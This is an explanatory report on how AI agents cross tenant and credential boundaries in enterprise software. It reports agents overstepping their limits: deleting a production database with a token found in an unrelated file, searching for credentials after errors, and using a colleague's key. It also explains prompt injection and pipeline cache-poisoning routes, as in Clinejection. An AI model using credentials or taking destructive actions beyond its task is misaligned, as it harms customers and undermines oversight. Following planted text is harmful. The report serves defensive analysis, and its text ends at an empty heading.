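# How AI agents cross tenant and credential boundaries in enterprise systems, and how it is detected

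## What counts as an agent crossing a tenant or credential boundary?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running code or operating other software. Companies use agents to look up records, manage calendars, answer support tickets, and write and release software. This work requires access to systems that hold data. Like other software, an agent gets that access with a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. A boundary crossing happens when an agent reaches a credential, a system or a customer's data that its task did not cover, whether or not the system allowed it. In software that many companies share, a single misdirected read can expose one company's records to another.

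Software held credentials long before agents did. Companies have automated work through code for well over a decade, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a consultation paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They expect agents to increase the scale and range of this automation because an agent picks its own steps with little human supervision.

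### One request, from the user to the database

Suppose a company sells booking software to hotels. Each hotel is a tenant, a customer of a shared service whose data must stay separate from other customers' data. The software stores all the hotels' reservations in the same database tables, with a column that identifies which hotel each row belongs to. A manager who runs two of the hotels, Harbour and Hill, opens the software's built-in agent and asks how many rooms Harbour has sold for the weekend.

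The manager is the principal, the party for whom the agent makes requests. A principal can also be a company or another piece of software. When the manager logged in, the identity provider, which keeps the user accounts, issued a token. This short text travels with her requests and carries a signature that lets a receiving system verify that nobody has altered it. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. Hers might allow reading reservations but not changing prices.

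A model only produces text, and the application around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools and data, governs this step. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP as having a host application that runs the conversation with the model, a client inside the host that maintains the connections, and a server that offers tools, each with a name and a list of arguments. For the manager's question, the model's output contains a call to a reservations tool, with Harbour and the weekend's dates as the arguments. The host can block the call, allow it under a policy, or ask the user to approve it. The paper describes this human approval as the main, and often the only, defence against harmful actions by agents.

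If the call goes through, the server verifies the token, checks that this manager may see Harbour, and queries the database, often under a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than to a person. That account may be able to read every hotel's rows, in which case only a filter in the query limits the result to Harbour. The rows then enter the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, which may be the answer or another tool call. Booth and colleagues point out that an agent may repeat this loop, fetching tools and data several times for one request.

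The credentials used to update the booking software are more powerful. Engineers release new versions through a CI/CD pipeline, an automated service that builds, tests and releases software, and a pipeline that changes live systems must hold the credentials to do so. Booth and colleagues list work in such pipelines among the likely enterprise uses of agents. An agent working there may be within reach of credentials that open far more than one hotel's bookings, and whoever misuses one of them can pivot, that is, use access to one system to gain access to another.

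### Scope, entitlement and task authority

People speak loosely of what an agent "has permission" to do, and the phrase covers three separate limits.

| Limit | What it covers | Where a system can find it | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The actions and resources that a credential permits | In the token, or in the settings of the account | The manager's token: read reservations. The service account: read every hotel's rows |
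| Entitlement | All the tenants or resources that the principal may lawfully reach | In the identity provider's records | Harbour and Hill |
| Task authority | What the principal meant the agent to do | Often only in the wording of the request | Harbour's room sales for one weekend |

Now suppose the manager asks the same question and the model calls the tool with Hill as the argument. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual check. Let E(p) be the set of tenants that a principal p is entitled to access, and let t be the tenant named in the call. The service returns t's rows if t belongs to E(p), and refuses otherwise. Here E(p) contains Harbour and Hill, so the call passes. The token is genuine, its scope covers reading reservations, and the filter returns only Hill's rows. The read looks like any other in the audit log, the system's record of which identity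 did what and when.

But the manager did not ask about Hill, so the agent crossed a boundary when it read Hill's bookings. This may be harmless, since she could have looked at those bookings herself. It is not harmless if the agent then includes Hill's guest list in an email to one of Harbour's suppliers, or if text planted by an outsider prompted the agent to read the bookings.

Baig and colleagues describe a case of this kind as a cross-tenant read that succeeds even though the check worked, but their formal security goal is looser and would allow it. The goal requires only that every row returned in a session belong to a tenant in E(p), and the read of Hill meets that requirement. They say this is the strongest goal available unless one also restricts which of the principal's tenants the agent may act for in a given session.

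A machine can test the looser line, which considers only entitlement. Task authority is harder to test because it depends on what somebody meant, and a manager who types "how busy are we this weekend?" may mean one hotel or both. Booth and colleagues put open questions to industry about how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to grant it the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. NIST has released a summary of the replies and is still collecting comments, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. However, a test of entitlement alone would pass any use of a key belonging to the principal's own company, even one unrelated to the task. A somewhat vague definition is better than one that misses those cases.

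The more serious crossing also exceeds the manager's entitlement. The service account's scope covers every hotel, so if the query's filter fails, the manager's agent may receive a competitor's guest records. The account's blast radius, meaning everything someone could reach by misusing it, is the whole customer base. Scope can also be narrower than entitlement. A token that worked only for Harbour would have blocked the read of Hill, without anyone having to work out what the manager intended.

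### Four routes across a boundary

Sometimes the agent acts correctly and a fault in the shared service causes the crossing. For example, the agent requests Harbour's reservations and the service returns another customer's. Baig and colleagues explain that when every tool applies its own tenant filter, n tools and m tables create up to n × m places where a filter can be forgotten, and a missing filter returns other tenants' rows without an error. This fault has to be fixed in the service, since better behaviour by the model would not prevent it.

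Another route is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in order to make the model follow someone else's instructions. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. This is indirect injection because the applicant has no access to the system and only writes something it will process. In the hotel example, someone might put a line requesting Hill's guest list in a supplier's PDF. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a web page runs as a database command, because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in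 that process separates an instruction from a document. David C doubts that anyone will ever be able to prevent prompt injection in the same way.

Security engineers class this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority for a party who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

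Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He also observed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when they added the licence. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user could then have passed on only rights he already held. An agent that reads a supplier's PDF while holding the manager's token is in the same position as the compiler. David C thinks the agent's position is worse, because engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only lower the risk and limit the damage.

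Agents also overstep without anyone prompting them to. Bonner (2026), in *AI Agents in Production*, relays a Financial Times report that engineers at Amazon let Kiro, a coding agent, change a customer-facing system without the usual approval by a colleague. To solve a problem, Kiro reportedly deleted the system's environment and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Amazon publicly attributed its incidents to user error. The deletion of data at the software company PocketOS is another example. In such cases, the agent pursues a legitimate goal by means that its credentials permit but its principal did not intend. "Confused deputy" is the wrong name for them because the agent serves no outside party's purpose.

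In the remaining route, an intruder directs the agent, often with a stolen credential. Applied mechanically, the task authority test is misleading here, because the agent does exactly what its principal, the intruder, wants. The agent still crosses a boundary because the intruder has no entitlement in the victim's systems and so has none to pass on. The routes are not always clearly separate. The July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, by agents that another company was testing, fits this route only in part.

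### The incident at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 tests these distinctions, because most headlines blamed a "rogue" agent while the company denied that the agent had done anything beyond answering a question. The first account came from The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which set off a chain of effects that gave some engineers access to systems they had no permission to see.

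The exposure of sensitive company and user data lasted almost two hours according to Futurism, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. Engadget reports that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach.

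NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* quotes Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton as saying that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton said that the employee knew the reply came from a bot, and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". According to Clayton, the engineer who acted on the reply could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

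Her description of the agent's conduct is accurate but leaves out that the agent had no approval to post. The engineer had requested an analysis, and the agent wrote to a forum that other people read. The tool could post there, so the act was within its scope, but on The Information's account it was outside its task authority, which makes the post a minor boundary crossing. The data exposure was a separate event. A person carried out the step that led to it, and for about two hours Meta's systems gave engineers more access than their entitlement covered. In none of the published accounts did the agent read the data or use a credential that its task did not require. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, treats the two events as one and says the agent's unapproved act led directly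 to the exposure, so a count of agent crossings based on such entries would get this incident wrong.

This case is easy to confuse with another one at Meta in August 2026. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that a Meta model itself exploited a security flaw in a third party's system during an evaluation.

How we classify the March incident affects which controls we would expect to have prevented it. If the published sequence of events is right, the agent's credential played no part in the exposure, so narrowing it would not have helped. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro much the same, saying that the agent needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output. An approval step before posting would have held back the advice. A second person reviewing the change would probably have caught the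 mistake, whether the advice came from an agent or a colleague, though the unspecified further issues leave some doubt.

Bonner, who writes for the security company HiddenLayer, argues that the distinction between user error and agent error is "largely academic" if companies give agents the access and trust of human engineers without equivalent controls. This is persuasive about responsibility, since the company chose the arrangement in either case, and "user error" can be a convenient way to close an investigation early. His argument is less useful for deciding what to fix. He attributes both the Meta and Amazon incidents to misconfiguration and excessive permissions, and recommends giving agents only the permissions their task requires. That advice suits the Amazon incident, where by his account Kiro had a human engineer's permissions and used them itself. It fits the Meta incident less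 well, because the access that mattered there was the employee's.

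## Why do agents read and use credentials that their task did not call for?

In other incidents, unlike the one at Meta, the only problem was that an agent read or used a credential, although no attacker was involved. An agent doing ordinary work may read a password because it is in the same file as something the agent needs. It may also use a key it has found to get past a refusal partway through a task. Even if the agent never uses a secret it has read, copies end up in places where the owner did not put them.

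### How a secret enters the model's context

Software needs credentials when it runs, so developers usually put them in a configuration file in the project's folder or in environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to the programs it starts. A coding agent on a developer's machine can typically read both. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for this arrangement, in which a program inherits all the privileges of its surroundings rather than being granted each credential separately.

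Connecting agents to tools adds secrets to the same places. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88% require a credential, and 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard under which a user approves limited access and the service issues a token for it. A static key must be stored where the server can read it. The security company GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 were valid. It notes that quickstart guides tell developers to paste credentials into these files. It also examined 6,943 machines compromised in an attack on software packages and found 33,185 different secrets on them, nearly five per machine.

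Some secrets are in instruction files that developers write to tell an agent how to work on a project. Radware's *The New .env* reports that some of these files contain live keys. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Radware attributes this to developers pasting in the real key, because a placeholder would not work, and leaving it there.

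Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can create such a file itself. It asks before running a command, and if the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, another security company, found 104,185 public copies of this settings file, with 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro counted 1,105 repositories as exposing real secrets, and in 539 of them Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file. GitGuardian, Radware and Apiiro all sell protection against such leaks, and public repositories are not a fair sample of what companies keep private. Still, the figures make it plausible that an agent on a developer's machine will come across a working key.

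An agent that needs one setting often reads the whole file, where a person would look for the one line, and everything in the file enters the agent's context. If the model runs on another company's servers, the application sends the context there to get each output, so any credentials in the file leave the company. Human approval is unlikely to stop this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which file reads go ahead without review because they change nothing, and reports that users of the ordinary mode accept 93% of approval prompts.

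A case from November 2026 followed these steps closely. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a service for hosting code. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

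The ten reads happened because the project's instructions directed the assistant to the file, where somebody had put the other secrets next to the token it needed. The assistant went beyond those instructions when it retrieved every environment variable. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer, the network security company that reported the case, said that engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials directly, and that agents do not retain rules from one session to the next. NordLayer found the case with its own product, AI Scout, and benefits if customers think such leaks are common. TechRadar's article does not name the engineer's company, so outsiders cannot easily check the story.

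### Why printed output becomes exposure

Chen and colleagues measured a related leak in agent skills, packages that people install to extend what an agent can do. A skill contains instructions for the model and often scripts for it to run. On 12 February 2026, the researchers recorded all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an open-source marketplace, and drew a stratified random sample of 17,022. They first searched the sample for text and code that handled credentials in a risky way, which left 3,156 candidates.

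The researchers then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, each carrying a marker unique to the skill to make leaks traceable. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times with hostile instructions planted in the content it processed. These runs flagged 1,427 skills, and three of the researchers reviewed them all by hand. They found that 907 had used credentials only as their documentation declared and their function required. The other 520, about 3% of the sample, contained 1,708 security issues. The reviewers attributed the issues to carelessness in 437 of these skills and to malice in 83.

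Debug logging, meaning messages that a developer has a program print to show what it is doing, accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. This is the 73.5% of vulnerabilities that the paper attributes to logging. Those 1,007 issues are about 59% of all 1,708.

Printing a token is a minor fault in a script that only its developer runs, because the token appears on the developer's own screen. When an agent runs the script, the agent framework adds the printed output to the model's context so the model can check whether the script worked. The token then goes to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation, and anyone who can query the agent can ask for it. One Google Workspace skill printed both an access token for the account and a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens later.

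Fewer skills leak in ordinary work than the totals suggest. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs but leaked when the researchers planted hostile instructions. That leaves 200 skills, or 1.2% of the sample, that leaked in at least two ordinary runs. The researchers also report that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. The true number may also be higher than 200 because the initial search discarded most skills before anyone ran them and could have missed some leaks.

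A further 249 issues, in 107 skills, came from credentials written directly into the skill. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development in their commit messages, and the researchers suggest that coding assistants spread the practice. They may be right, but the figure means little without knowing what share of harmless skills show the same signs. Most developers removed the credentials after the researchers notified them, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

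### When the agent meets an obstacle

A key in the agent's context, or in a file it can open, becomes more dangerous when something blocks the task. Logins often fail because a key is expired or incorrect, and a common fix is to supply another key. This is sensible for a developer who owns both keys. But the error message does not show who owns the second key or what it is for, so an agent can use that key when it should not.

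Anthropic keeps an internal log of such misbehaviour by its agents. In one entry, an agent hit an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens without asking permission. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it "happened to find". It treats this separately from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one.

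In a second case from NordLayer, reported by TechRadar, an employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the approved MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether creating an API token, a key that lets software send requests to the platform directly, would offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The employee proposed the bypass, though TechRadar describes the case as an agent bypassing company restrictions. If the employee was entitled to read those pages, the assistant did what the employee wanted and the breach was of company policy. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents look for ways around a refusal on their own.

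### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the commercial coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which live customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

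By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when a credential mismatch stopped it. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This required a Railway API token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know that it also allowed every other operation, including deletion. The agent sent one request, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the production data was gone in nine seconds.

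The backups on the same volume disappeared too, and the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes and that every one of them was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, from the whole account down to a single project, which a customer can narrow further to one environment such as staging. PocketOS's token had the broadest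 level. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice of level clear, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed.

Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and it recovered the database with all the customer's data. At the time of the deletion, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. API deletions now have the same delay, which Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May with a reference to this incident. The delay makes a mistaken deletion easier to reverse, but it would not stop an agent from reading data with a token it had found.

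Crane is the only source for several details, including the credential mismatch, the search for a token, the unrelated file and the nine seconds. Reports differ about where the token was. The Daily WTF, a site about programming failures, takes Crane to mean that PocketOS kept the token in its code, but Crane mentions only "a file" and Railway mentions only the user's machine.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the data, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It listed rules it had broken, including one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git tracks changes to code, so that rule's wording did not strictly cover deleting a storage volume. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, calls the explanation revealing. It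 is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the model wrote it after the event, in reply to an upset customer. A model can give a fluent reason that is not what caused its action. The request that Railway received is better evidence of what the agent did.

If the explanation is accurate, the agent was overeager, in Anthropic's sense, when it used a token from an unrelated file, and it made an honest mistake when it took the volume for a staging resource. The token belonged to PocketOS and its scope permitted the deletion, so the agent lacked only authorization from its task.

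### How often models use credentials they find

Incidents do not show how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many agents met the same situation and stopped. Developers' documents from 2026 mostly have the same limitation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Anthropic reported "rare instances" of Claude Mythos 5 trying to get round restrictions to finish a task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes both passages, and neither includes a frequency. Anthropic's post on auto mode mentions 52 real overeager actions, but Anthropic staff picked them for testing, and the post does not give the number of sessions they came from.

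To measure directly how often agents do this, Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset, cut each one partway through, and had a model continue it for up to three exchanges. A second model wrote the user's messages and the tools' replies, and steered the session towards a chosen situation. In one situation, the user asks the agent to upload its code and open a review request for colleagues. The service rejects the agent's own credential, and a valid one belonging to a named colleague is in a nearby file. The researchers ran three situations on three models, for 900 runs in total. They also repeated one of the other situations, involving a read-only file, after adding a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions.

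| Situation | What counts as overstepping | Runs out of 100, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The service rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's credential | 1 to 6 |
| The user only asks "how" or "why" questions | Changing files | 6 to 31 |
| A file that the task must change is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94 |
| The same file, with a written rule against changing it | Getting round the protection | 0, 0 and 13 |

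DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's credential most often. In one run it wrote that "switching accounts might be risky", switched anyway, and opened the request in the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could close the request, the agent used the colleague's account again to close it.

The credential figures probably understate how often an agent misuses a key once it has found one. Lim and Neo say that in several runs the agent never came across the colleague's credential. If it found the credential in only half of 100 runs, for example, 6 misuses would be 6 out of 50, or 12%. With 100 runs per model, the gap between 1 and 6 misuses is also too small to rank the models with confidence. The tools' replies were simulated, and the auditor and judge came from the same family as one of the models under test. However, a human reviewer agreed with the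 judge on all ten credential cases in a check.

The written rule made agents much less likely to bypass the read-only file's protection. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs, once after describing the rule as "a hard constraint". Lim and Neo did not test a rule against using other people's credentials, so it is uncertain whether one would work as well.

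*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the wording of a request affects how often agents overstep. Its benchmark has 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs, and counts unauthorised changes as well as reads of sensitive files. On a set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what the user had authorised, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed only that statement. These rates cover many kinds of action, such as deleting unrelated files, so they are not rates of credential use.

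The product around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5% across models, while Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Within one product, rates differed between models by up to 15.9 percentage points.

A product can also block the use of a credential after the agent has decided to use it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, one agent tried to send an administrator's token to a destructive function of a mock service, and an enforced gate denied the request.

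Some tests are less informative about ordinary work because their instructions encouraged agents to overstep. In a simulated company described in the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, the lead agent had orders to have its sub-agents "creatively work around any obstacles". Agents that entered outside companies' systems during developers' tests are also a separate case, because they were not doing a company's everyday work.

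### Careless provisioning or a disposition to finish

One explanation for all this is careless provisioning: companies leave powerful keys where agents will find them. Another is that models have a disposition to finish the task, and treat a refusal as a fault to repair. A simple formula shows how the two fit together. Let R be the event that something blocks an agent while a credential that would get it past the block is within reach. Let U be the event that the agent then uses that credential without authority. Then

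P(U) = P(R) × P(U | R).

Provisioning mostly affects P(R), the chance that the situation arises. The model's disposition affects P(U | R), the chance that the agent uses the key when it does. The product around the model can affect both, since it controls what the agent can open and when it must stop and ask.

When secrets only enter an agent's context, the way people provisioned them explains most of the evidence, and we don't need to assume that the agent was eager to finish its task. In NordLayer's first case, the assistant followed instructions to a file where somebody had mixed several systems' secrets. The skills leaked secrets because their developers left print statements in the code. Provisioning does not explain why the assistant later retrieved every environment variable.

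Provisioning alone does not explain why agents use the keys they find. The agents at PocketOS and in Anthropic's log reportedly searched for a token after an error, rather than coming across one by chance. Lim and Neo gave three models the same 100 sessions, and in most runs the model did not use the colleague's credential, even though it was meant to be available. The models differed more clearly on the read-only file, where one kept overstepping after it was given a written rule and two stopped. But this effect of wording complicates the idea that models have a fixed disposition to overstep, because an agent that stops once it has a clear rule may simply have misunderstood its authority before.

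Guccione calls the PocketOS deletion an access control failure "enabled by unconstrained autonomy". That description fits the evidence better than blaming the model or the token alone, because the deletion required both a token with account-wide permissions and an agent that would use it.

An experiment that varies the two separately would provide better evidence. Researchers could give the same models the same blocked task with no usable key in reach, with a key in a file the task requires, and with a key in an unrelated file, and record whether the agent saw the key before or after it was blocked. If agents used only keys they had already seen, tidier storage would solve most of the problem. If they regularly searched unrelated files after being blocked, that would suggest a disposition to look for keys. Repeating the runs with each key clearly labelled with its owner and purpose would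 show how much of the behaviour comes from misunderstanding. Companies could add field data by counting every time an agent is blocked while a usable key is within reach, including the times it stops and asks.

Companies can move keys out of agents' reach before this question is answered. Doing so lowers P(R) whatever the model's disposition, and using credentials that are limited by design can also lower it. A written rule works only if the model follows it, and Kimi K3 did not always follow the rules it was given.

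## How does an agent in a build pipeline become a route to other systems?

A build pipeline holds powerful keys by design, whereas a coding agent on a developer's machine often finds such keys because somebody carelessly left them there. Many projects now also run an agent in the pipeline to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. On a public project, anyone can write the text that this agent reads. An outsider who gets the agent to run code may then be able to reach the part of the pipeline that publishes the software.

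### What a pipeline job holds

Most known cases involve GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A project's workflow files list the jobs to run and the events that start them, such as a new issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub provides a temporary machine for each job.

Every job gets a repository token. The project's settings determine whether this token can only read the code or can also change it, merge pull requests and write on issues. The project can also store other secrets and pass them to the jobs that need them. A job that runs an agent needs a key for the model's provider, one that updates a live service needs a credential for the cloud account, and one that releases a package needs a publishing key for a registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript packages.

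Jobs also share a cache, where they save downloaded components so that later jobs start faster. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that any workflow running on the project's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if its settings never mention caching. Jobs often execute what they restore from the cache, so a job with almost no secrets can affect what runs in a job that holds the publishing keys.

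A job's access to secrets also depends on the event that starts it. GitHub normally withholds secrets when an outsider's pull request starts the job. The pull_request_target trigger instead runs the job with the project's own permissions and secrets. Projects use this trigger for chores such as labelling pull requests, but it is dangerous if the job also runs code from the pull request.

### From an issue title to a release

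An agent that sorts issues has to read what strangers write, and the same job gives it a token and tools, which together are all that prompt injection requires. Human approval, the main defence for agents on a developer's machine, is usually missing in build pipelines. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Arent's notes from a talk by a researcher who tests agents for weaknesses, describes agents that run pipelines and sort tickets overnight while nobody reviews their inputs or outputs or approves each action.

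Several more steps must happen before the outsider's text can affect a release, and each depends on a condition the project can change.

| Link | Condition that must hold | Setting that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text reaches the agent | Anyone can start the job, and their text enters the model's context | Start the job only for people who can already change the code |
| The agent runs the outsider's code | The model follows the text and has a tool that runs commands | Give the agent only tools for reading and labelling issues |
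| The agent's job affects a more privileged job | Its token can change code, or the release job loads a cache that it can write | A read-only token, and no caches in release jobs |
| The privileged job gives up the release credential | The job executes what it loaded on the machine that holds the publishing key | Build in one job and publish in another |
| The credential reaches users | The key works outside the pipeline and covers the real product | A credential that GitHub and the registry issue for one run, and a separate publisher account for test versions |

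Some of these settings have bigger drawbacks than others. Restricting who can start the job defeats the purpose of an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. Separating the build from the publishing step protects the key, but the publishing job could still release a build that somebody had tampered with. Keeping caches out of release jobs adds a few minutes to each build.

The condition in the second row also differs in kind from the rest, because it depends partly on what the model does with a given text. Suppose a model follows planted instructions with probability p, and an outsider makes n independent attempts. The chance that at least one works is

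1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model refuses 99% of the time, an outsider who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The outsider can keep opening issues until the project notices the failed attempts and blocks the account. But the agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, however many times an outsider tries.

### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow to sort new issues using Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code inside a pipeline job. The settings let any GitHub user start the job and let the agent run shell commands. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) calls this combination "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

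The sorting job had access to little of value. Its token could read the code and write on issues but could not change the code, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's models. But it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which builds and publishes a test version. Willison (2026) points out that both jobs used the same name for the cache entry that held their downloaded components. GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing entry, but it discards old entries when the cache is too full. In November 2025 it began doing this immediately instead of once a day. Khan says that poisoning a cache, meaning replacing genuine entries with hostile ones, was much harder before that change.

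The nightly job held three publishing keys, one for npm and two for editor extension stores. These keys could do the same things as the production keys. Both extension stores tie a key to the publisher, and Cline published its test and production extensions under one identity. On npm, the test and production versions of the command-line program were the same package.

Khan tested the entry point in his own copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up through several channels, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes.

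An attack followed the researcher's demonstration. While replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It checked npm's management page for organisations, which showed no active tokens because the page did not list the exposed one. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token.

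On 17 February, an unknown party used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous release except that it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The company says that its extensions and source code were unaffected and that nobody took user data. The harm was small because the intruder chose a harmless addition, but they could have used the same token to publish malware.

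It is less certain how the intruder got the token. Khan found failed runs of the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool he had released publicly. He considered the sorting agent the most obvious way in but said he could not tell whether the intruder had used it. Cline's account explains what an attacker could have done through the agent, then skips to the use of the token. Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that contained the instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is right to say that the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent. Outsiders can be sure that a publishing credential leaked and that someone misused it, but the agent's part in the leak is only probable.

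In response, Cline removed the agents that handled issues and reviewed pull requests, took caches out of every workflow that handles publishing keys, and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It now tests whether a token has stopped working. Cline says its npm releases have carried signed records of their origin since the corrected version, but the security company StepSecurity says that earlier genuine releases already had them and that 2.3.0 did not. If so, Cline already had a safer way to publish, but it gave no protection while the old token still worked.

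### The hackerbot-claw campaign

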